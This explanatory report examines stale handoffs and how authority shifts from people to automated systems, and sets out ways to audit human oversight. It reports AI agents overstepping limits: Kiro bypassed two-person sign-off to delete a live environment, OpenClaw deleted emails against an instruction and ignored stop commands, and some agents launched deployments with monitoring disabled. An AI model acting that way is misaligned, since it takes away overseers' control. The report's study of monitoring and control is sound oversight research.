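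Even within Robodebt, the share of wrong debts is uncertain because the government cancelled the averaged debts without recalculating each one from payslips. That was fairer than making people prove their innocence again, but it means nobody knows how many recipients owed the full amount, a smaller sum or, like the woman in the example, nothing. The legal finding doesn't depend on that number, because an average wasn't adequate proof of a debt even when it was correct.

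RealPage's acceptance figures are more useful in this respect, because they cover landlords nationwide over more than six years rather than a few bad decisions. But the government selected them for a complaint, and they describe only one company's product. To find out how common such arrangements are, a researcher would have to ask a random sample of organisations what happens when nobody responds, then check a sample of the resulting decisions, including those nobody has complained about.

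## Accident and incident reports on stale handoffs

Marine accident reports contain some of the most detailed accounts of stale handoffs because ships record their course and speed automatically, and investigators can compare those records with what the officers say they believed at the time. Reports about AI agents are newer and often rely on one user's description of what happened.

### A cruise ship on estimated positions

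The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

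The ship's autopilot steered along a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 50 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The satellite signal returned briefly, then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, the default the cruise line had chosen when it configured the equipment. That meant it estimated the ship's position from the last known position, heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current.

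The receiver signalled the switch to dead reckoning by chirping for one second and showing "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas hadn't programmed its autopilot to check for that mark because it expected a GPS receiver with no satellite data to send blanks. STN Atlas said it had learned during the ship's construction that a second radio system would back up the GPS, but that nobody had told it about the switch to dead reckoning. The autopilot therefore treated the dead-reckoning estimates as satellite positions and stopped correcting for the wind, which slowly pushed the ship west towards shallow water.

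The danger was that the receiver sent estimated positions that looked exactly like measured ones. If its default had been to send blanks instead, the autopilot would have switched to its own dead reckoning and highlighted the change on every navigation and radar display. The ship might still have sailed on estimated positions, but the crew would have known it.

The autopilot constantly calculated its own position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. The alarm did not catch the error because both devices were using dead reckoning with the same compass and speed readings, so the two wrong positions matched almost perfectly. The officers had learned to trust this alarm because it usually sounded when satellite reception was poor, so its silence seemed to confirm that the GPS was working.

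### How each watch passed on the error

The master (the ship's captain) required his officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart could not serve as an independent check on it. Each officer who came on duty took over a chart that showed the ship on course. All of them later said they hadn't seen the two codes on the receiver's screen, though they knew what the codes meant.

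On the last evening, the officers met several signs that the chart was wrong.

| Time on 10 June | What happened | How the officer on duty responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | A buoy showed up on radar when and where the chief officer expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes | He assumed it was that buoy, though glare from the sun kept him from seeing it when the ship passed it at about 19:20. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away |
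| 20:00 | The second officer took over | The chief officer didn't mention that he had identified the buoy only by radar |
| Soon after 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| About 21:45 | The master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy | He said yes, although he hadn't, because the GPS showed the ship on track |
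| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer again did nothing |
| About 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | He switched to manual steering, five minutes before the grounding |

The master visited the bridge twice during the second officer's watch and saw a chart and a radar map that agreed. He believed he was supervising the officers, who believed they were supervising the automation, but for about 34 hours the ship had been following estimates that did not account for the wind.

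The default and the stale handoff each made the other more dangerous. By default, the receiver kept supplying positions after the signal failed, so nothing stopped and nobody had to make a decision. The officers then passed those positions from watch to watch as fact and used them to explain away what the lookouts could see. An officer could have dealt with the fault on the first afternoon if the receiver had signaled it clearly, and the default would have done little harm if the officers had checked the positions against an independent source.

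The officers had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the ship's true position when it ran aground. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing that system's position with the one the officers were relying on. A fresh, sceptical officer could probably have found the error within minutes, which suggests that automation bias was a large part of the problem. The officers still had the time and means to turn the ship, but the information they needed wasn't on the console where they spent most of the watch.

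The depth alarm was also on an outdated setting. The crew normally set it to three metres at sea and to zero in port, where it would otherwise sound constantly. After the grounding, investigators found it at zero. At three metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes earlier and given the officer another chance to avoid the accident.

### Two sailors and one steering control

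On the US destroyer John S. McCain, an unnoticed handoff led to a fatal collision in less than four minutes. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), at 05:19 the commanding officer noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to leave steering at the helm and move speed control to the lee helm, the station beside it.

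The crew used touch screens to transfer the controls. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports the NTSB's finding that at 05:20:39, while the crew was still transferring the throttles, steering control also moved to the lee helm. The rudder, which had been about three degrees to the right, returned to the centre, and the ship began turning left. The sailor at the helm reported that the steering had failed.

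The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down. The crew hadn't linked the two throttles, so the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept its speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. The crew then tried to steer from an emergency station near the stern, where someone briefly moved the rudder hard left. Less than a minute before the collision, they regained control and turned the rudder right. The ships collided at 05:24, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

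The steering worked the whole time. The helmsman thought nobody could steer, while the sailor at the lee helm could have steered but didn't know it. The commanding officer thought he had transferred only speed control. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes this as confusion about "who had control of what".

For the first part of the emergency, the ship's course depended on where the rudder moved when steering changed stations and nobody gave a new rudder order. That position was in effect a default, and a sailor who had known about the transfer could have corrected it with a small turn of the wheel. The software hadn't taken the decision from the crew in any useful sense, because it wasn't steering to avoid the tanker.

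Although the crew missed the signal showing which station had control, they could have recovered without it. A large red button on the console would have returned steering to the helm, but the crew thought it sent control to the stern. In findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the NTSB concluded that pressing the button would probably have prevented the collision.

An earlier choice of mode made the accidental transfer possible. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains that the ship was using a backup manual mode without the usual safeguard against unintended transfers, so one station could take over steering without the other's agreement. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this equipment use computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, so in this case more automation would have protected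 human control.

Inadequate procedures and fatigue contributed along with the design. The written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control between stations, and the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day. The sailor at the lee helm said he hadn't slept at all that night. A rested, well-trained crew might have noticed the transfer at once. The Navy still decided to replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls.

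In laboratory tests of takeovers, researchers nearly always tell participants that a transfer of control is coming. The McCain's crew ordered one transfer but unknowingly made two, so they looked for a mechanical fault when they should have checked who had control.

### Waymo and the blackout

Software can also hand a decision to people who have no time to make it. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

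Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask the company's remote staff to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals during a Saturday power outage, but that requests for confirmation came in a spike. Staff fell behind, and their slow replies added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, which raised the question of what a car does when it can't reach anyone.

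In this case, the handoff consisted of the car's request and the decision about when to cross. This arrangement works if cars send requests only occasionally and at different times. The number of requests grows with the fleet even on ordinary days, and a blackout makes many cars send the same request at once. Each request concerned only one dark traffic light, so the problem was visible only in the pattern across requests.

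A person formally made the final decision on those crossings, but a car waiting for an answer was already affecting everyone behind it. Holding a payment in the refund shop until a clerk responds inconveniences one customer, while the same rule on a street can block the road. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

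People at Waymo still controlled the fleet as a whole. As the blackout went on, the company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. By 5 January 2026, it was also rolling out an update to give every car more information about regional power failures. O'Kane (2025) reports in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* that the update was meant to help cars get through dead signals "more decisively".

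That update probably moved some decisions to software. If a car that has information about a blackout requests confirmation less often, its software decides some crossings that a person would previously have checked. How much authority this moved depends on how often staff used to tell a car to do something else. The update mostly removed a delay if staff nearly always approved the car's choice, but it also removed a safeguard if they sometimes stopped a bad one.

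The change was still a deliberate delegation, because Waymo knew what had gone wrong and chose a new rule. The people who set that rule kept authority over a whole class of crossings, much as the refund manager keeps authority over small claims, while the remote staff lost some of their say over individual crossings. A backlog prompted the change, as it would in the refund shop, and the easiest way to shorten a queue for human review is to send fewer cases to it.

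Waymo could also fix the rule while keeping a person involved. An employee could declare a blackout in one district, and every car there would then treat dead signals as four-way stops without requesting a human decision each time. That declaration would replace hundreds of nearly identical decisions. The update may work much like this if a person supplies or checks the outage information, but not if the cars get it from an automatic feed.

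Some crossings would still need individual attention. Waymo says police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. Following a four-way-stop rule is wrong when an officer is waving cars through, so a person's judgement would be more valuable there than at an empty crossing. A good update would keep the requests from crossings like these and drop the routine ones.

### Access that an agent inherited

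In December 2025, Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident from published reports. An engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned the agent to fix a bug, and it inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass Amazon's usual requirement that two people sign off on changes to live systems. The agent decided to delete the environment it was working on and recreate it.

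The engineer's access was the stale handoff. The company had given a trusted person unusual powers, presumably expecting that person to decide when to use them. An agent then began using the same powers without the engineer deciding on each action. The missing second signature should have been a warning, but the agent had inherited the engineer's access, so nobody had to ask for one.

This was also arguably an ordinary permissions mistake. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, and a tighter limit on access would have stopped either of them. But the engineer would first have had to decide that deletion was a sensible way to fix the bug, while the agent could decide this and act without any person agreeing.

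Wang and colleagues don't establish whether the engineer saw the planned deletion before it ran, and who had real authority depends on that. If the engineer read the plan and approved it, a person made a bad decision on the agent's advice. If not, the engineer delegated a bug fix and the agent turned it into something much larger. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards. Wang and colleagues write that this was at least the second such disruption in a matter of months, so Amazon could have tightened them earlier.

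### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and had added "don't take action until I tell you to". Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent's memory system dropped this instruction.

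Yue noticed the deletions and told the agent from her phone to stop, but it continued. According to Wang and colleagues, she had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

At the start, Yue had kept every decision for herself, and her instruction was clear. She believed that it still applied, but the agent's record of the conversation had changed, and she had no obvious reason to check it. She seems to have had no warning that the instruction was gone before the deletions began.

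This incident resembles the case of the summarised €200 refund limit, except that the losses were real. But one incident isn't enough to establish that the shortened memory was the cause. Agents sometimes ignore instructions they still have, and neither Huang nor Wang and colleagues present a log of what the agent had in memory when it began deleting.

The failed stop commands were a separate problem. Whether or not the agent had lost the original instruction, Yue was now watching and repeatedly told it to stop, but she had no working way to stop it from her phone. A restriction set outside the agent's memory, such as email access that let it read but not delete messages, would have protected her from both failures.

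### Two ways to classify agent failures

Two research teams published large classifications of agent failures in 2026. They show how rarely published accounts identify a stale handoff as such.

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public collections of incidents involving AI and other automated systems. They searched these for agents, removed duplicates, and read the linked reports to exclude cases that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between the agent and people. This left 695 incidents, each of which someone had reported publicly and a volunteer or editor had added to a collection. The team defines agents broadly, so the 695 include chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding agents. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions.

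The team sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. In 44 of the 695 incidents, authority that a user had granted for one purpose extended to something else. The Amazon outage is one of these. In another, Microsoft Copilot kept returning content from earlier stored copies of more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

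For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out users' complaints that agents had departed from what they expected, then divided the 6,623 it found into 23 categories.

| Classification | Category | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Authority extended beyond its original purpose | 44 of 695 incidents |
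| Wang and colleagues | An attempt to stop the system or return control to a person failed | 42 of 695 incidents |
| Mittal and colleagues | The agent kept to a plan that events had made obsolete | 35 of 6,623 descriptions |
| Mittal and colleagues | The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 863 of 6,623 descriptions |

The third row, the closest match to a stale handoff, makes up only about 0.5% of the descriptions. But both teams had to classify failures by what people could see. Wang and colleagues cite Yue's emails as an example of a failed attempt to stop an agent, because that was the most visible part of the incident. In the Reddit data, a similar complaint would probably count as an ignored instruction, since a user can rarely tell whether an agent forgot an instruction or disregarded it. Some of the 863 descriptions in the last row could therefore be stale handoffs.

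Not all of the 42 failed stops should count as handoff problems either. In one, a companion chatbot continued its sexual advances after users had rejected them, which is a serious failure but has little to do with outdated information.

Both collections are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the eligible ones. Mittal and colleagues chose strict settings for their language model, so most of the failures it flagged were real, but in a test it found only about two-thirds of the failures human readers identified.

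Neither set of counts measures how common a failure is, as both teams acknowledge. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it. The users also tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice. If stale handoffs are hard to notice, few people will post about them.

### Hindsight and the handoffs that went well

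The Royal Majesty's second officer had a working radar map, an hourly chart and a report that the ship had passed its entrance buoy, and they all agreed. His failure to act on the red lights is hard to understand for readers who know that the lights were on Nantucket. Allowing for that hindsight doesn't excuse everything he did, such as telling the master that he had seen a buoy he hadn't.

At about 20:42, the crew of a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship near the Royal Majesty's true position because they thought a ship that size shouldn't be there. In retrospect, the call looks like the clearest warning of the night, but the NTSB considered it reasonable that the second officer didn't reply. The message didn't sound urgent, and the position in it was about 17 miles from where he believed he was, so it would have seemed meant for another ship.

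People's later accounts of what they checked can also be wrong. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course, and investigators found no sign that Loran-C was faulty. Without the ship's records, the inquiry might have accepted that someone had made the comparison. Most incidents with AI agents become public without records of that quality.

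Nobody investigates a handoff that goes well. The Royal Majesty's receiver had switched to dead reckoning before, during short spells of poor reception, and satellite positions had usually returned within minutes. On those occasions the default was useful, or at least harmless. Without a count of such occasions, the grounding can't show whether falling back quietly to estimates is a bad rule in general or one that needed a louder alarm and a time limit.

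The incident reports also don't count the times that inherited permissions or summarized conversations caused no trouble. Agents may use borrowed access safely thousands of times for each outage, and many summaries may keep every instruction that matters. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals comes closest to such a count, but it doesn't separate the crossings that cars handled alone from those that a person confirmed.

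## How a shift in authority can be detected

The approval rate is the easiest measure of human review to collect, but it is very weak evidence of whether anyone is reviewing. If one approval prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. They differ by an average of one rejection per 1,000 prompts, and in about 37% of runs of that length, no dangerous prompt appears and both approve everything. A reviewer who rejected one prompt in 1,000 at random would match the perfect reviewer's rate while approving nearly every dangerous prompt.

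Looking for mistakes in past decisions is better, but a random sample usually contains too few. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 items, 20 of which have defects. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The chapter is about software that grades work, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

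### Planting errors among real cases

A seeded test overcomes the shortage by adding known errors. Pistillo and colleagues cite two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, projects images of fictitious weapons onto its officers' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the officers spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from real patients, without seeing the test samples' known results. Laboratories that fail to do this face sanctions.

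The refund shop could run a similar test. A tester would take wrong proposals that staff or customers had discovered, change the names and amounts, and put them in the clerks' ordinary queue. The payment system would have a list of the planted claims, so no money would move if a clerk approved one.

Suppose the clerks stop 3 of 20 planted errors. Their catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 38%. This rules out a true rate of 50%, but the true rate could still be as low as 4% or as high as 33%. If the clerks stopped 30 of 200, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to about 10% to 21%. Anthropic's study of approval prompts had a margin of about two percentage points because it used 1,053 testers, more than most employers could recruit.

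Comparing individual clerks takes even more planted errors. If four clerks get five each, one who misses all five could still have a true catch rate of up to about 52%.

A tester could get almost any catch rate by choosing errors that are easier or harder to spot, so a change between two tests of similar difficulty is more informative than either rate alone. The tester should also count how many sound claims the clerks reject.

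A low catch rate can have causes other than careless reviewers. TSA also runs covert tests, in which its staff try to get guns and simulated bombs past security. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed tests from 2002 to 2007 and noted that a failure could be due to the equipment, to officers who didn't follow procedures, or to the procedures themselves.

The refund shop could separate these causes by showing each missed claim to an experienced colleague, on the same screen and with no time limit. If the colleague also approves the claim, the screen probably lacked the necessary information. If the colleague stops it, the shop can show it to a second colleague at the clerks' usual pace. If the second colleague misses it, they were probably short of time. If they stop it, automation bias is the likelier explanation for the original mistake.

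The tester should also check that rejecting a claim stops its payment. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that can stop the action. The tester could reject some planted claims and see whether the payment system still receives an order to pay them. A drill like this might have revealed that the Cursor question panel accepted answers after its timer had expired, or shown Yue that she couldn't stop her email agent from her phone.

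### When reviewers suspect a test

If a tester adds ten dangerous prompts to 1,000 real ones, of which one is dangerous, a reviewer who assumes that any dangerous prompt is a test will be right ten times out of 11. Pistillo and colleagues think that seeded tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch dangerous prompts in everyday work, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. A reviewer who mistakes a real attack for a test could also be slow to report it.

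Planting errors less often makes them harder to recognise, but it also makes the test much longer. At one planted error per 1,000 prompts, a tester needs 200,000 prompts to plant 200. An employer could instead tell staff that tests happen all year without saying when. If this makes reviewers more careful, they are more careful every day, so the catch rate still fairly measures their normal work.

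After the test, the tester can show reviewers a mix of planted and real errors and ask which were planted. If reviewers can tell them apart better than chance, the catch rate may apply mainly to errors that look planted.

The results also have to reach someone who can use them. In 2016 GAO found that individual airports had not submitted all their X-ray test results to TSA's national database, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. This limited how much TSA could use the results to improve training.

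### Records that reveal a default

Planted errors mostly test the people who look at a case. To find the cases that nobody looks at, an organisation has to record how each case ended, with separate codes for a person's decision, a timeout, an auto-accept setting or standing rule, and another model's approval. Cursor's agent received an expired approval as a rejection, so a count of rejections in a log that did the same would include decisions nobody made.

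If the share of cases that people decide falls from 80% to 65%, real authority over individual cases has moved, even if the written policy hasn't changed. The log can't show whether the shift was deliberate, so an auditor has to find out who set the rule and whether they expected it to cover so many cases.

The time spent on each decision can reveal approvals that nobody considered. An approval made in less time than it takes to open the order record is good evidence that nobody checked the claim. Counting these approvals is more useful than averaging decision times, because a clerk who goes to lunch with a claim open adds an hour to that claim's time. Once clerks know about this measure, some will wait a minute before clicking, so a slow approval is only weak evidence that somebody checked.

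Override rates need breaking down by reviewer and type of case. In this invented example, the overall rate stays at 5% for two years.

| Size of claim | Overridden last year | Overridden this year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €200 | 360 of 9,000 (4%) | 450 of 9,000 (5%) |
| Over €200 | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| All claims | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |

A manager who reads only the bottom row will see no change, but clerks now override the software's proposals on large claims about a third as often. The software may have become better at large claims, or the clerks may have stopped checking them properly. Planting errors among the large claims in both years would help show which happened. If the clerks catch the same share of planted errors each year, it is more likely that the software improved.

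Averages can be misleading in AI research too. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may still be involved in most of a company's research while agents lead every task in one line of it. They suggest that companies report such lines separately.

The shop also needs a history of its settings that records the old and new values, the date, who made each change, and why. Logging only staff changes isn't enough, because a vendor can change a default remotely. Anthropic introduced its 60-second rule for unanswered questions this way, without a changelog entry. Comparing a daily copy of the active settings with the previous day's copy would catch changes that nobody at the shop made.

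An organisation can also estimate the effect of a new setting before turning it on. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that sits between an AI agent and its tools and allows each action, denies it or sends it to a person. Before new rules take effect, the organisation can run stored cases through them and list the actions that the system would newly allow, deny or send for review. Any newly allowed actions that people used to review are decisions those people would no longer make under the new rules.

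### Giving approvals an expiry date

To detect stale handoffs, an organisation needs to record when each approval was given, what facts it relied on, when the software acted, and whether the facts were rechecked in between. An auditor can calculate from these records how old each approval was when the software acted on it. For a random sample of payments, the auditor can also compare what the approving clerk saw with what was true when the software made the payment.

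The shop can then choose how long an approval should last. If the relevant facts change at random about once every ten hours, an approval must expire after about half an hour to be at least 95% likely to still match the facts whenever the software uses it. But each expired approval goes back to a clerk, so a short limit can create a backlog in which other approvals expire. When the software can read the relevant facts itself, it can check them again just before it acts, which takes much less of the clerks' time.

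VeriWeave combines the two approaches. Suppose a company's rules let an agent install new software only with a current approval for the change. If that approval has expired, VeriWeave sends the action to a person. It also records the time of each decision and the version of the rules it used, so an auditor can replay the decision under the same rules.

In 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave made the right choice about 98.9% of the time and never wrongly allowed an action. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested it on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations. Two people had labelled these cases independently and agreed on every one. Here the rule-based systems were more cautious than the people, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the human decisions. Extra caution can be useful, but every needless referral takes reviewers' time away from other cases.

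An agent may also keep working on a job that now belongs to another agent. Jarmak describes a safeguard that gives each assignment a number, which goes up whenever the work changes hands. Agents' requests to change a system must include this number, and the system refuses any request with an old one, even if the first agent never learned that it had lost the job. Each refusal is also a record of a stale handoff.

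Information can get lost when one agent passes work to another. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends tracking how long these handoffs take and how completely the information is transferred. An auditor could measure completeness by listing the conditions in a supervisor's original instruction and checking which ones reach the last agent. AWS also warns that two agents can wait for each other indefinitely while each operation looks healthy, so it recommends an automatic response when a wait exceeds a set limit.

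### Comparing an agent's actions with its grant

An agent may start using its access in ways that the person who granted it didn't expect. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes a way to detect this without reading the agent's prompts or files.

Software between the agent and its tools labels every action with an identifier for the grant of authority it falls under. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's grant has its own identifier, linked to the first. For each grant, an auditor can list every combination of tool, type of action, type of resource and level of sensitivity that the agents have used. The combinations used early in the job are the baseline. The method flags the grant if a high-impact combination that is not in the baseline appears, such as sharing something outside the company for the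 first time, and no new approval accounts for it.

In Mishra and Sharad's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the company's fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads a sales spreadsheet, which is clearly part of the job, and searches the customer database, which plausibly is too. It then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. These last two steps each add something new to the list, and the user hasn't approved either.

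The identifiers are necessary because it isn't always possible to tell from ordinary logs which grant an action belongs to. Suppose an agent doing two jobs for the same person reads two documents and posts two messages. The log would be the same whether one job needed both documents and the other both messages, or each job needed one of each. Mishra and Sharad prove that this ambiguity is general. In their simulations of three kinds of work, grouping actions by the identifiers in ordinary logs typically recovered 6% of a grant's actions in one kind, 4% in another, and all of them in the third. In a small trial, adding the new identifiers delayed 95% of actions by less than 0.3 milliseconds.

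These experiments tested whether an auditor could reconstruct what happened under a grant, but not how often the flags would point to a real problem. The method misses actions that bypass the software attaching the identifiers. If the agent had too much access from the start, that access becomes part of the baseline. The method also counts new activity as explained even if someone approved it without reading.

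If an agent that used to open test data starts opening customer records, the method would probably catch the forgotten rule that lets it run any Python command. It would miss the instruction to pay late-parcel claims during a postal strike, because the software would keep paying the same kind of claim with the same tool after the strike ended. To catch that, the shop needs to put an expiry date on the instruction.

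### Apollo Research's measures for AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose measuring how much control people still have over AI research that agents carry out. One measure is the share of planted flaws that neither monitoring software nor people identify. A planted flaw could be a change to a company's code that secretly gives an outsider access.

Suppose monitors flag 90 of 100 planted flaws, and people find two of the other ten. The combined miss rate is 8%, and it would have been only 10% if the people had found nothing. The company therefore has to report the people's result separately, because the combined rate can be low even when human review is poor. It should also report how many flagged flaws a person acted on. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, so a monitor could flag a planted flaw and no one would see it.

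Another measure is the total time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the repair. If the total rises when many flags arrive at once, reviewers are probably falling behind. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately any flags that agents resolve without a person. Otherwise a company could improve its times by letting agents handle more flags, which would move more decisions away from people.

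Measures of repair time also have to include unfinished repairs. At a 2019 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the chair quoted GAO's finding that TSA's covert tests had identified nine security vulnerabilities since 2015 and that TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. An average of finished repairs only would have left out all nine. GAO's *Aviation Security* recommended that TSA set time frames for addressing the vulnerabilities it discovers.

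Two more measures track how far agents can direct research themselves. One is how autonomously they work on each type of task, and the other is how much computing power and access to training runs they can get without a person's approval.

The remaining measures concern decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model or weaken the monitoring of its agents. The company would first list these decisions. A tester would then submit deliberately flawed proposals and count how many the people in charge reject. The company would also report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision itself.

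Testing executives with deliberately flawed proposals would be hard to do at a useful scale. A company may make only a few decisions of this kind each year, so its executives would soon notice 20 fake ones. Somebody would also have to reveal each flaw before anyone acted on it. Rehearsals based on old decisions would be safer, but the executives would know they were rehearsals.

Companies and researchers have tried parts of this programme.

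| Measure | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic reviewers. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag |
| Three delays | OpenAI has published all three for one incident. Anthropic has said how soon its reviews usually happen |
| How autonomously agents work | Anthropic has published overall shares, but no breakdown by type of task |
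| Flawed proposals for reserved decisions | Pistillo and colleagues cite no company that has tried this |
| Agents making reserved decisions | OpenAI has reported agents that launched deployments with monitoring disabled, but it is unclear which decisions companies reserve for people |

OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Refund software probably falls outside this category.

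The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

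The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system operates, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties cover much of the information and means a person needs to control a decision, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. A company could install a stop button, train its staff and still give them ten seconds per case. A regulator might then argue that the oversight wasn't effective, and a seeded test would be good evidence for that. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce.

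The required logs may also omit the information an auditor most needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion about roles, poor delegation, or people not exercising oversight. A company that deletes its logs after six months also can't compare this year's override rates with last year's.

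These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

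### An audit of one support desk

Suppose the refund shop audits its support desk in March (all figures here are invented). The software proposes 60 refunds an hour, eight hours a day, for 20 working days, or 9,600 refunds. Two clerks can veto a proposal within ten minutes, and a proper check takes four minutes. The auditor first looks at how each case ended.

| How the case ended | Number of cases |
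|---|---|
| Paid under the rule for claims below €20 | 1,800 |
| Paid under the instruction from the postal strike | 600 |
| Paid after ten minutes without an answer | 1,200 |
| Approved by a clerk | 5,820 |
| Rejected or changed by a clerk | 180 |

The clerks decided 6,000 cases and approved 97% of them. But 2,000 of the approvals took less than ten seconds, which isn't long enough to open the order record. The clerks therefore checked at most 4,000 proposals, or 42% of the total.

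The settings history explains the other endings. The current manager reviewed the €20 limit in January and kept it, so the shop has deliberately delegated those payments. A supervisor wrote the postal-strike instruction in December without an expiry date, and the strike ended in January. In February, an update from the software vendor cut the veto window from 30 minutes to ten, and nobody at the shop chose or noticed the change.

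Next, the auditor plants 40 wrong proposals among those that clerks can veto, and shows a colleague the ones that the clerks approve.

| What happened to the planted error | Number | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk stopped it | 15 | None |
| Nobody opened it within ten minutes | 7 | Too little time |
| A clerk approved it, but the colleague stopped it | 10 | Hurry or automation bias |
| The clerk and the colleague both approved it | 8 | Missing information |

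The catch rate is 37.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 54%. The auditor also rejects ten planted claims during the ninth minute and finds that the payment system has already accepted three of them, so the clerks have less time to veto a claim than the screen shows.

To look for stale approvals, the auditor picks 200 payments that clerks approved and checks the courier's records to see whether each missing parcel had arrived before the payment went out. Ten had. If the same 5% applies to all the clerks' approvals, the shop paid about 290 such claims in March, but the sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 140 to 520.

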